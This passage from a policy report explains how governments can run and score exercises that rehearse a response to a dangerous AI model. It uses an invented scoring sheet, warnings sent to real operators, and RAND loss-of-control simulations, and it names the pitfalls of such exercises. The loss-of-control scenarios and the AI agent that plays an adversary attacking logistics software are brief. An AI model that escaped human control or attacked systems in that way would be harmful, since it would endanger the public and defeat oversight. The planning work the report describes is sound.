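The notetaker records what players do, with times. The targets here are illustrative, and the last column is an invented result.

| Item | How to measure it | Target | Example |
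|---|---|---|---|
| **Minutes to name the decision-maker** | From the reading of each inject until someone names one post and nobody disputes it | 10 or fewer | 35 after the third inject |
| **Share of actions with a confirmed legal basis** | Actions for which the legal adviser can point to a law or agreement, divided by all actions ordered | 100% | 7 of 12, or 58% |
| **Hours to reach operators of critical systems** | From the decision to warn them until 18 of 20 real operators have replied | 4 or fewer | 6.5 |
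| **Exit condition set** | Whether each restriction has both a condition that ends it and a final date | Yes for every restriction | Yes for one of two |

Testing the third item requires sending real messages, because players in a room will always assume that their warning arrived. The organisers should ask 20 operators beforehand to take part, without telling them when the messages will come. Every message should start with the word "exercise", because a leaked message about a dangerous model could otherwise cause the alarm that the plan is supposed to prevent.

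In the example, the legal result matters most. If the five actions without a legal basis include a compulsory order, the government could lose in court or have to improvise, as it did in June. Officials should therefore not combine the items into one score, because a team could score well by quickly issuing orders it has no power to issue.

### How exercises mislead

#### Designers steer the outcome

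Whoever writes the scenario largely decides what players will worry about. RAND emphasised loss of control and gave players a list of possible actions, so it is unsurprising that they asked for ways to shut down machines. An exercise is even less reliable when the people who wrote the plan also write the scenario, because they will tend to invent a crisis that their plan can handle.

Someone who did not write the plan should write the exercise's injects, the scripted events that players must respond to. At least one version should be a false alarm, in which the model turns out to be ordinary and the right decision is to stop. Britain is arranging for independent experts from outside government to scrutinise its preparations for the most significant national risks, according to a minister's description in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026). Such experts could also review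 the story before an exercise.

A designer can less easily decide a game's ending in advance when the opponent reacts to the players. In a game described in *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China. When the American side defended some systems, the agent attacked undefended logistics software instead. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* evaluates an AI system that played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The system put believable pressure on them but was poor at imitating leaders' psychology and friction between institutions. Such a system would probably be better at playing a hacker than a worried chief executive, so a person should play Larkfield.

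#### Players know it is a game

Nobody in an exercise risks a career, a lawsuit or a hospital's patients. Fotescu, an expert quoted in the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, made a similar point about a NATO cyber simulation. He said a game was "not really pushing us into the real-life conditions" of war, when people are far more emotional.

Organisers can't recreate that fear, but they can rely less on what players say they would do. They can watch players make real phone calls and draft the legal order, and give the spokesperson 20 minutes to finish a statement. Part of the test should also be unannounced. If the duty officer knows the date, a quick answer that morning is little evidence of how quickly they would answer on an ordinary Sunday night.

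#### Small samples prove little

All four of RAND's groups wanted a private channel to China. RAND chose and invited the groups, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the share of similar groups that would want a channel could be as low as 40%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If ten groups out of ten had wanted one, the lower limit would still be only 69%.

The published runs are also only a selection of those conducted. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of such simulations, while the reports on Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift together cover 14. The rest may have produced similar results, but outsiders can't check.

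Organisers who want to compare two versions of a plan should run the same scenario with several groups and change only the plan. Most governments will manage only one or two exercises a year, so they should use them to look for failures. One exercise is enough to show that a phone number is wrong or that a minister lacks a power the plan requires, but a success is much weaker evidence that the plan works, since another team might fail on another day.

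#### Nobody uses the lessons

After an exercise, players return to their normal work and the report can easily go unread. Each failure the exercise reveals therefore needs someone responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a second test. Somebody from another department should confirm the fix, because the person responsible has an incentive to declare it finished.

In 2026 the G7's financial authorities followed much of this approach when they tested improvements from earlier exercises. In April a British minister told Parliament that the government had used the findings of Exercise Pegasus, a recent rehearsal, in a new pandemic strategy published in March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). But a new strategy is only part of fixing the problems an exercise finds, and Britain had a pandemic strategy before Covid-19 too.

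In the example on the scoring sheet, the legal adviser might have a month to find a legal basis for the five unsupported actions or remove them from the plan. A desk check would then confirm the result. The slow warning to operators would need another live test, which officials could run in an afternoon without waiting for the next full exercise.
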